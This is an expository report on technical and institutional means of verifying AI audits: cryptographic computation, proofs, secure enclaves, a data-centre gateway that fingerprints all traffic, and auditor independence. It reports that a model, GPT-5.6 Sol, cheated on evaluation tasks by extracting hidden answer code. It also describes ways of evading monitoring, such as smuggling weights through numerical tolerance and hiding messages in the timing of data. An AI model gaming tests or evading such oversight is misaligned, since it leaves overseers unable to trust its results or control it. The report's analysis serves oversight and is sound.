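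Even when half or more of the parties may cheat, protocols can keep the inputs secret and prevent a false result, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But a cheater can stop the computation, sometimes after seeing the result but before the others see it. Richard Cleve showed in 1986 that no protocol can prevent this in general.

| Parties | Cheaters allowed with unconditional security | Cheaters allowed with a broadcast channel | Cheaters allowed if any of them may stop the computation |
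|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

An audit computed by the developer and one auditor falls in the top row. The developer could wait for the score and stop the test if the model failed. If a regulator counted every stopped test as a failure, a corrupt auditor could stop tests to extort money from an innocent developer. Five parties can finish the test even if two of them cheat, so either attack would need a third cheater.

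One honest auditor out of five was enough to report a violation, but three of the five must be honest to guarantee that the joint computation finishes. Captured auditors could therefore block the computation as easily as they could refuse to unlock a key under the 3-of-5 rule. Regulators could separate the two jobs by letting auditors who take no part in the computation report violations based on other evidence.

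### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the computation. If the developer splits the weights of a weaker or better-behaved model, three honest parties will compute a correct score for the wrong model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers have a commercial reason to do this, because the version that sells best may not score best in an audit. An auditor can cheat in the same way by supplying easy questions.

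The result can also reveal a secret. In the small example, the developer knows that its own number is 7, so it can work out from the sum of 12 that the auditor's number is 5. Dong and colleagues state that PUMA does not protect against attacks that work from the results. In a real audit, an auditor who could request a score for any set of questions could request scores for one question at a time and learn whether the model got each one right. Scores by topic would show the developer which topics to train on before the next audit.

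The parties therefore have to agree in advance how many results to release and in how much detail. Releasing only a single total is safest, but like the red or green light of a nuclear information barrier, it leaves out detail, including near-successes that a tester would want to follow up.

Multi-party computation no longer keeps its inputs secret if too many parties collude. Two of PUMA's three parties could combine their shares on a private computer and recover both the weights and the questions. The third party would see nothing unusual, and the developer's access logs would show no copying. All the parties may also run the same software, in which case a single flaw could expose every share at once.

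Making the parties more independent slows the computation. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) measured two-party versions of BERT-Base, an older model with 110 million weights that classifies text rather than writing it. Processing one text took 5 to 24 seconds on a simulated local network and 38 to 301 seconds on a simulated long-distance connection. They regard the long-distance connection as the realistic case because it is hard to guarantee that parties do not collude if their servers are in the same building or belong to one provider.

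### Proofs that anyone can check

The public still has to trust the parties in a joint computation, because they could announce any score if enough of them colluded. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust, because anyone can check it.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as a short fingerprint that locks a large piece of data. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but any later change to them will show up as a mismatch in the proofs.

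ZKAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to build an audit on commitments. The developer commits to its training data and its weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. It can then answer auditors' questions, such as whether the data included a certain copyrighted work, with a proof for each answer. But proving the training was slow. In the comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), ZKAudit took 328 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 3.5 million weights, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

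Liang and colleagues do not try to prove how the developer trained the model. In zkLLMPoT, the developer proves only how well the finished model does on questions that the auditor chooses:

1. The auditor announces what it will measure and which scores count as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor send the questions.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the stated score on those questions.
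5. The auditor checks the proof.

The order matters because a developer that saw the questions before committing could train the model on them first.

A proof can be short because random checks expose false claims about lines and curves. Two different lines modulo 17 agree at no more than one of the 17 possible values of x. If the developer claims that the sum in the earlier example lies on 11 + 8x instead of 12 + 7x, the false line agrees with the true one only at x = 1. A checker who asks for the value at a random x therefore has a 16 in 17 chance of exposing the claim. The developer cannot change the line after hearing x because it has already committed to that line.

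Proof systems turn a model's whole run into such claims, using curves of higher degree and numbers that can be 256 bits long instead of numbers below 17. The checks run backwards from the score through each layer to the committed weights. Liang and colleagues put the strength of their proofs at about 127 bits, so a cheating developer has roughly one chance in 2¹²⁷ of passing.

### What a corrupt auditor can still do

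A colluding auditor cannot fake a pass on a claim that the developer must prove, because a regulator can ask for the proof, and the developer has no valid one if the model failed. The proof also protects an innocent developer from extortion, since the developer can publish it if an auditor falsely reports that the model failed. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor honestly reports whether the proof is valid, but this assumption hardly matters if the regulator checks the proof too.

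The auditor can still help the developer before the proof begins, by choosing easy questions, setting a generous pass mark, or revealing the questions before the developer commits. Several auditors could prevent most of this by drawing the questions at random from a large pool to which each has contributed a secret part. To draw one of 17 sets of questions, for example, three auditors each commit to a secret number and then reveal them all. If the numbers are 4, 11 and 9, the sum is 24, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17, so they use set 7. One honest auditor who picks a number at random makes the draw random, because the others had to commit before they knew that number. An auditor who dislikes the outcome could refuse to reveal its number, but everybody would notice.

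In zkLLMPoT, the developer sees the questions after it has committed, so each set works only once. Bucknall and colleagues had already made this criticism of ZKAudit and a similar proposal, both of which show the developer the whole audit. A test set for attacks on power grids takes experts a long time to write and is dangerous if it leaks, so auditors could rarely justify using one up. Liang and colleagues mention as future work protocols in which several parties jointly hold a model or jointly set the questions.

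The proved statement is also narrow and normally concerns the probability that the model assigns to certain texts. A model that assigns a low probability to a harmful answer may still give it after a clever prompt or a little more training, so a proof is no better than an ordinary test at showing that a dangerous ability is absent. The proof covers only the model to which the developer has committed, and it does not show that customers get that model. To show that, the developer would have to attach a proof to the answers that customers receive.

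### Costs

The published systems do different jobs on different machines, so their running times can be compared only roughly. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of the 62 private systems they reviewed and found only one with directly comparable published results.

| System | What it does | Weights in the model | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Writes text while hiding weights and questions | 7 billion | 200 seconds for the first token, 164 for the next | Dong and colleagues |
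| zkLLM | Proves one pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | Proves one step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | Proves a score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered | Liang and colleagues |

Dong and colleagues report a headline figure of about five minutes per token. The 200 seconds are for a question of only eight tokens, run on three large servers over a very fast local network. At 164 seconds per token, an answer of 500 tokens would take about 23 hours. If the model needed 50,000 tokens to attempt one of the ten intrusion tasks in the grid audit, that attempt would take 95 days.

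Newer systems also protect against parties that deviate from the protocol. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia et al., 2025) ran BERT and GPT-2 with three parties about as fast as systems that assume everybody follows the protocol, though both models are far smaller than PUMA's. In earlier systems of this kind, the number of messages grew with the square of the number of parties. In *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang et al., 2026), it grows in proportion to the number of parties, so going from three parties to nine would triple the number of messages instead of multiplying it by nine. This makes it more practical to bring in extra auditors.

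Size remains the main obstacle. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights in both 2024 and 2026, while the largest ordinary models have passed a trillion. They project that a model with 70 billion weights would take between two minutes and several hours per token. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) reached 70 billion in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, but with a model whose weights are public. Their method would suit an auditor who wants to test a published model on rented computers without showing anyone the questions.

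Multi-party computation is already practical for small models, which may include the filters that screen users' requests for dangerous content. Huang and colleagues found that two parties with a good long-distance connection could run BERT-Base on 0.14 texts per second in batches of 128. At that rate, they could test a filter of that size on 1,000 secret prompts in about two hours.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more developed, but they still take much longer than the computation they prove. AI chips are fast because they work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems need 256-bit numbers. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although not all at once. At two to four minutes per step, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would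 take two to four weeks to prove on one processor. It is therefore not yet feasible to prove completely how a developer trained a frontier model.

Proving a test score takes much less computation. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 questions would take one processor about 36 hours, or 100 processors about 22 minutes. Committing to the 13 billion weights would take roughly another half hour, but only once for each version of the model. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues estimated the 131 seconds by adding separate measurements of the model's operations, some of them interpolated, so a complete run may take longer.

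Their measurements stop at 13 billion weights. If the time kept growing as slowly as it did between the smallest and largest models they measured, a question for a model with a trillion weights would take about 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the question would take nearly three hours. Memory might become a limit before time does, since Xia and colleagues found that a fine-tuning proof for a model with 13 billion weights was already too large for a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

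Other designs may be much faster. Xia and colleagues list a system from Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B. At that speed, proving the 50,000-token intrusion attempt would take 16 minutes. Gemma's weights are public, so that demonstration did not need to hide them. A proof of an intrusion attempt would cover only what the model wrote. Somebody else would have to confirm that the simulated grid responded as a real one would and that the attack succeeded.

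For long tests of large models, a secure enclave is a faster substitute, but everybody has to trust the company that made the chip. Alternatively, several providers can run the same computation, with a referee to settle any disagreement. Xia and colleagues note that this needs only one honest provider, but each provider needs a copy of the model, so the protection against collusion also creates more possible leaks.

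An auditor cannot introduce any of these methods alone, because only the developer can split the weights or commit to them. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies and found that customers of AI services likewise could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's help. A regulator could start by requiring developers to commit to the weights of every version they release or use internally. An auditor could then demand a proof about that exact version months later, after the developer had replaced it. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured, committing to a trillion weights would take one processor about a day and a half.

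## Trials of sealed hardware and designs for monitoring data centres

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and can sign a statement identifying the code that the enclave runs. A developer could put its model weights into an enclave, an auditor could add secret test questions, and both could learn the score without seeing each other's secrets. This is much faster than multi-party computation, but both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

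### How an enclave proves what it runs

An auditor who runs a test on somebody else's computer faces two risks. The owner might read the questions, or might run a different program and send back invented results. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave guards against both. To stop the owner from reading the questions, the chip encrypts its memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. To show which program is running, it goes through four steps:

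1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. The fingerprints cover everything from the operating system to the test program.
2. **Signed report.** The chip signs the fingerprints with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
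3. **Reproducible builds.** A fingerprint is only a long number, and the auditor needs to know which software it belongs to. If the same source code always produces exactly the same file, the auditor can build the software from its public source and calculate what the fingerprint should be.
4. **Release on a match.** The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprints. They also send the chip a new random number that has to appear in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. They release the weights and the questions only if everything matches.

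The report also contains a new encryption key for sending data to the enclave, so another machine that forwards a genuine report still cannot read the data.

If several auditors rebuild the software, a single honest one can expose a substituted program by publishing the mismatched fingerprints. But a matching fingerprint only identifies the program, and an enclave would also run and sign a program that sent the auditor's questions to the developer. Both sides therefore have to read the code first and remove features such as remote logins.

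Parts of the code may themselves be secret. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out its sensitive parts, while a program checks that the blacked-out code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Some trust is still necessary even if all of this works. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layer of software, because its source code is closed. This layer is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use against any one of them. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the enclave. The protection would also fail if the chip maker lost control of its keys.

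### The GPT-2 and Gemini trials

In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure on public material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of both, and Anthropic and the institute read and approved the code before the enclave ran it.

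The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial rehearsed the procedure but provides little evidence about security, since there was nothing to steal.

The trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 involved real secrets. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI used questions that MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, had never shown to any model. These questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used questions meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

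| | GPT-2 trial, 2024 | Gemini trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Chips | AMD processor, Nvidia H100 | Intel processor, Nvidia H100 |
| Who checked the enclave's report | Services run by Microsoft and Nvidia | Services run by Google |
| What the evaluator could see | The model's complete design, which was public | Questions and answers, but not the weights or all of Google's code |
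| What the developer could see | The test code, but not the data inside the enclave | Neither the questions nor the answers |

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the trial's purpose to keeping an exam paper from a student. Google normally promises outside testers that it will not log their questions, but this trial was designed to keep the questions out of Google's ordinary systems entirely.

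*Double Blind Evals* puts the enclave's overhead at less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia article. The paper doesn't report running times or scores from its own trial. Tests that look inside the model have a higher overhead. Pour Demain, a policy organisation in Brussels, used enclaves to run software that records a model's activations and can alter its internal representations. It measured an overhead of 33% to 38%, according to Tinfoil (2026), whose enclave service it used. At 38%, a test that normally takes 100 hours would take 138, which most auditors could probably accept in exchange for deeper access without a copy of the weights.

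Model size is a harder limit. The Gemini trial used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues plan to link many enclaves, but according to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between chips could then reveal secrets about the model.

As with multi-party computation, the developer could still supply the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the weights and code in the enclave match those the developer uses to serve customers.

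### Google's model on Google's cloud

An enclave normally protects a customer's data from the cloud provider. In the Gemini trial, the cloud provider was Google, which had also developed the model and was not supposed to see the evaluators' questions. Google's weights were well protected because they stayed on its cloud and the evaluators never received a copy. The questions were less well protected, for three reasons acknowledged in the paper.

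Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report. The evaluators could not fully reproduce the operating system from its open source code because Google builds it with private signing keys. Some of Gemini's code was too difficult to rewrite using open-source components, so it ran without outside inspection. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Under the usual guarantee, Google would have needed a chip maker's help to read the questions, but in this trial it could in principle have vouched for a false report by itself. There is no sign that it did, and it would have gained little by cheating in a pilot with a small model. The trial's design protects well against a developer that trains on the questions by accident, which is a common problem, but considerably less well against one determined to cheat.

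Some of these weaknesses have known remedies. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed a version of Google's enclave service in which Intel validates the report, so Google would again need another company's help to pass off a false one. The evaluators could also run the test on a different company's cloud. Neither change would reveal what the uninspected code does, so Google would still have to rewrite it or show it to someone the evaluators trust.

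The organisations involved are also less separate than they appear in the list of partners. The paper's lead author gives both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding from Google. Outsiders can examine PySyft, the OpenMined software that managed the exchange, because it is open source, but they cannot examine the whole system. The participants also wrote the main account of the trial.

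Enclaves in general have a mixed security record. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* assessed the same type of Google machine and found that the basic guarantees worked as intended but that weaknesses remained. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

Even a perfect enclave, like a zero-knowledge proof, would not stop a colluding auditor from leaking the questions beforehand or choosing easy ones. AVERI's staff also graded the answers, which Google could not see, so Google would have struggled to refute an unfair grade. The enclave could keep a signed and encrypted copy of the questions and answers. In a dispute, a regulator would open this copy to a second auditor, allowing a back-check without showing the developer the questions.

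### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

An enclave proves what happened during one test, but not what the developer's other chips were doing, which could have been training an undeclared model. Inspectors can visit data centres to look for signs of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such visits as possible now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

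Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a "Secure Gateway Device". The design is meant for international agreements, so the verifier might be a foreign government or an international agency. The gateway sits on every data line between the AI chips and the outside world. It fingerprints everything that passes and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. The developer stores the original data, and the verifier can later demand to have any part of it checked.

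Neither side would accept a gateway that the other had built alone, for the same reasons that apply to the boxes that measure warheads. Building it together would not solve the problem, because even experts cannot fully rule out hidden changes to a modern chip. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side therefore supplies some of the processors and watches what the other side's processors send.

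They can watch each other with optical splitters, which divide the light in a glass fibre between two outgoing fibres and contain no electronics. One splitter sits on the line that carries the fingerprints to the verifier. The developer receives a copy of every bit on that line and can recalculate the fingerprints from its own data, so it would see if the verifier's processor sent anything else. The developer cannot use the splitter to alter what the verifier receives.

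A sender can also hide messages in the way data travels, for example in its timing or in technical labels that the sender chooses. The gateway removes most of this freedom by sending data on a fixed schedule and replacing the labels with random numbers. A party that controlled the random numbers could hide messages in them, so the two sides produce them together by committing to secret numbers and then combining them. Auditors could use the same method to draw test questions.

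A challenge then takes four steps:

1. The verifier picks a stored fingerprint at random.
2. The developer looks up the prompts and answers that it covers and sends them to a separate, secure facility.
3. The facility runs the declared model on the prompts again and calculates the fingerprint of the result.
4. The verifier learns whether the two fingerprints match, but does not see the prompts, the answers or the model.

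If a fingerprint covered only one token (a word or part of a word), the verifier could work out the content by calculating the fingerprint of every token the model can produce and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens, or many packets of data, so that there are too many possibilities to try.

A corrupt verifier could ignore a mismatch, but it could not erase the fingerprint if someone else also had a copy. Additional splitters could send the same fingerprints to a second verifier, who could repeat some of the challenges even months later, as long as the developer was required to keep the data.

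### What random challenges can catch

The verifier does not need to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, a single challenge misses the false ones with probability 0.999. All 3,200 challenges miss them with probability 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the verifier has a 96% chance of catching the developer, regardless of the total number of records.

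| Share of records that are false | Chance that 3,200 challenges find one | Challenges needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |

The formula works well for violations that continue for a long time, such as serving customers with an undeclared model, but badly for a single event. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out at most about 40 gigabytes a second, or roughly 3,500 terabytes a day. Suppose the developer uses false records to smuggle out a secretly trained model of one terabyte. If the verifier draws all 3,200 challenges from that day's records, it has about a 60% chance of finding a false one. If it draws them from the whole year, the chance is about 1 in 400. The traffic estimate is deliberately high, and the verifier would be more likely to find a false record if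 there were less traffic.

The calculation also assumes that the facility recognises every false record. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so an exact match may be impossible and the facility has to tolerate small differences. In the worst case, a developer with 200,000 chips could use this tolerance to hide about 40 megabits a second in its model's answers, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues regard this as the most important remaining gap. They suggest that software published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2026, which makes AI calculations exactly repeatable, could close it.

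The developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and better data management could greatly reduce it. But the archive would contain customers' prompts and the model's answers, which would make it a new target for thieves.

The gateway is a specification that nobody has built. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 8,000 times less than the estimated traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, because most of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges, for example, use similar equipment to record every trade. It is less certain that the gateway would withstand skilled attackers. It also does not cover data that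 leaves by another route, so guards would have to make sure no other line, radio transmitter or storage device carries data out.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues assume that any one of these methods may fail. They propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
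|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the work they do | Flaws in the chips may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data for comparison with the declared work | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements point to undeclared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Only a few loyal people may know |
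| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict each other or the records | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies intercept messages or recruit informants | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The enclaves in the two trials are security features in chips, while the gateway is a network tap. A flaw in an enclave would not affect the gateway's fingerprints, which is the main reason to have both. The gateway's equipment would also be much easier to replace than the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

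Adding independent layers lowers the chance of missing a violation in the same way as adding independent auditors, but only if every layer could have seen the violation. Enclaves and a gateway in a declared data centre would reveal nothing about a hidden one elsewhere, and a cheating government would choose whichever route had the weakest checks. Baker and colleagues therefore require each layer to cover four questions:

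- Did the declared work take place as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

The gateway mainly helps with the first and third of these, and a sealed test with the second. To find hidden data centres, a verifier could track AI chips from the factory onwards or rely on informants.

The layers also share some dependencies. Network taps and physical sensors both produce data that needs analysing, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in secure computing facilities. If both layers used the same facility, a corrupt operator could disable them together (a common-cause failure).

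Whistleblowers and interviews do not depend on such a facility. They also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because a government that tampers with chips or sensors needs accomplices, who might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Not all of them would know about a violation, and the number of people who could report one will fall as AI takes over more of the work.

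### Who would run a facility that both sides trust

The facility that answers the gateway's challenges would receive the developer's model and samples of its customers' data, and the verifier would rely on the facility's results. The facility's operator could approve false records for the developer or steal the model for a rival.

Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the building. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers because it needs to trust the results, and a developer that wanted a false result would have to get past the verifier's guards. The developer controls everything around the computers. It limits how much data can leave, blocks radio signals and searches the staff on their way out, so a thief would have to get past the developer's guards. Secrets can go in but only short answers come out, as with the information barriers used on warheads.

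The divided building would still be vulnerable to bribery, and a government could seize it if it were on that government's territory. Two rival powers might find a neutral country more acceptable, but that country would have to protect the site against both powers' intelligence services. If the parties were a developer and its national regulator, a public institute could run the computers while the developer guarded the exits. One site shared by all developers would be cheaper than several, but a single break-in could expose every company's models.

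The choice of chips is also difficult, because repeating the developer's work exactly may require the same type of chip, and the verifier may suspect that its rival has tampered with that type. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software could take about 10,000 times as much computing. The verifier could instead translate some of the work to run on chips it trusts and check whether the results roughly agree. Scher and Thiergart list jointly trusted data centres among the projects governments would have to start early, because most verification methods need years of research.

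Baker and colleagues compare verification by a rival with verification by a third party. A developer or government may believe that a third party has less reason to steal its secrets. But a third party takes time to set up and lacks the intelligence agencies of a major power. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The UN's camera system in Iraq contained American listening devices, so a third-party verifier would also need to examine any equipment that governments lend it.

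Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find an organisation that all major powers would trust to monitor AI chips. They would instead put each chip in a sealed device with a second processor, which would check what the chip does and sign the result. The design would be public, and the device would erase its secret keys if anybody opened it.

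A device of this kind would still depend on people to make it, watch over the factory and approve new software, which Petrie and colleagues suggest installing about every three months. A chip that missed an update could stop working, so whoever controlled the updates could shut down a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues would allow a group of states to control the rules jointly. Under a k-of-n rule, four of five states might have to approve each change. One corrupt state could not misuse the updates alone, but any two could block an urgent security repair.

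The facility also needs a person or a program to run the tests. A fixed program reveals little beyond its result, but it cannot follow up an unexpected finding. Human testers can, but they remember what they have seen, so Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteers. They also suggest AI auditors, which could adapt their tests and then have their memory erased. Both sides would have to trust the AI auditor's judgement, and if one side had trained it, the other would have good reason to object.

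## What is known about AI audits so far

Apart from a few enclave trials, AI audits still depend on contracts and goodwill. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, estimated that non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the most capable models.

### Who audits and on what terms

The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far fewer resources. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people, had 15 to 20. Other private evaluators are more specialised, such as SecureBio in biological risks and Irregular in cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its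 release.

An evaluator normally negotiates a confidential contract with each developer, so regulators and the public rarely see the clauses on scope, access and publication. Developers mention outside tests in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but often don't name the tester or explain the method.

The deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of in early 2026 was a model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, some internal documents and a single staff interview. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks. Some developers updated a model partway through a test, or their overloaded servers switched to a weaker version without notice, so an auditor can test the wrong model even when nobody intends to deceive.

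Auditors have since gained deeper access, but much of the publicly known new access went to one non-profit, METR. METR's *Updates* list four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and tests of unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. If METR consistently misses some kind of problem, there may be no other outside team with enough access to notice.

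A developer's power over the final report varies by contract. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the unusually good terms METR obtained for its study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could veto the public report, and each saw a draft only a week before the planned publication date. But the companies could remove their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw before approving any disclosure, and the public would not learn that it had taken part.

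This right to leave silently could make a series of such reports misleading. Suppose five companies join, each has a 20% chance of an alarming result, and any company that gets one withdraws. The published reports would never contain an alarming result, although at least one company would have had one 67% of the time. Nothing suggests this happened in METR's study, but readers could not have known if it had.

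A few months later METR accepted stricter terms for its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could publish only with approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams (METR, 2026). The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

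The same evaluation illustrates how much an honest auditor's judgement can matter. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
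|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests measure reliably |

METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. It relied partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A captured auditor could have published only the lowest estimate, which followed the standard method, without stating anything false.

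### Money, computing credits and access

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, had earlier described a looser rule, under which employees other than senior decision-makers could provide up to half of METR's funding.

Apollo Research instead asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the fee never depends on the result, and Apollo accepts no other grants or investments from those it evaluates. These rules remove any direct reward for a favourable report, but Apollo may still hope that such a report will win it another contract. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, a central fund paid the auditors and the plants could not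 choose them.

Developers give METR free computing credits, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In March 2026, thieves used up about $600,000 worth of these credits, which is less than 1% of the $71 million that donors committed to METR in the six months before mid-August. METR probably receives more credits than that, but on these figures it could pay for many of its queries to public models.

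METR could not buy access to unreleased models, because only the developer can provide it. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions in the four-company study. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Few auditors are this open about the pressure on them. But an auditor can disclose only the influence it notices, and the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues greatly underestimated their own bias.

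The fear of losing access changes the price of an honest audit. In the basic model of bribery, an auditor stays honest if the expected loss from a false report, q × w, is greater than K, the most the developer would pay for silence. If an honest report would also cost the auditor future access worth L, the condition becomes

q × w > K + L.

The auditor can then be better off staying silent even if the developer offers nothing, as long as L is greater than q × w. The developer does not need to make a threat, because the auditor can work out the consequences alone.

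Auditors also depend on the developers' products. Free credits make it more tempting for an auditor to use a developer's own model to write software or sort evidence, and the auditor then shares that model's blind spots. Auditors depend on each other too. The AI Security Institute helps fund METR and works with it, so agreement between them on a finding is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected auditors.

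Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. METR's founder came from OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, previously worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may have friends at the company and sometimes still own its shares. No public register shows how many experts hold such shares. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it, but this rule does not cover friendships.

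Closer contact could strengthen the ties between auditors and the companies they audit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, asked people with experience of auditing and technology law about the idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who go to the staff's Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them apart from staff would make auditing harder.

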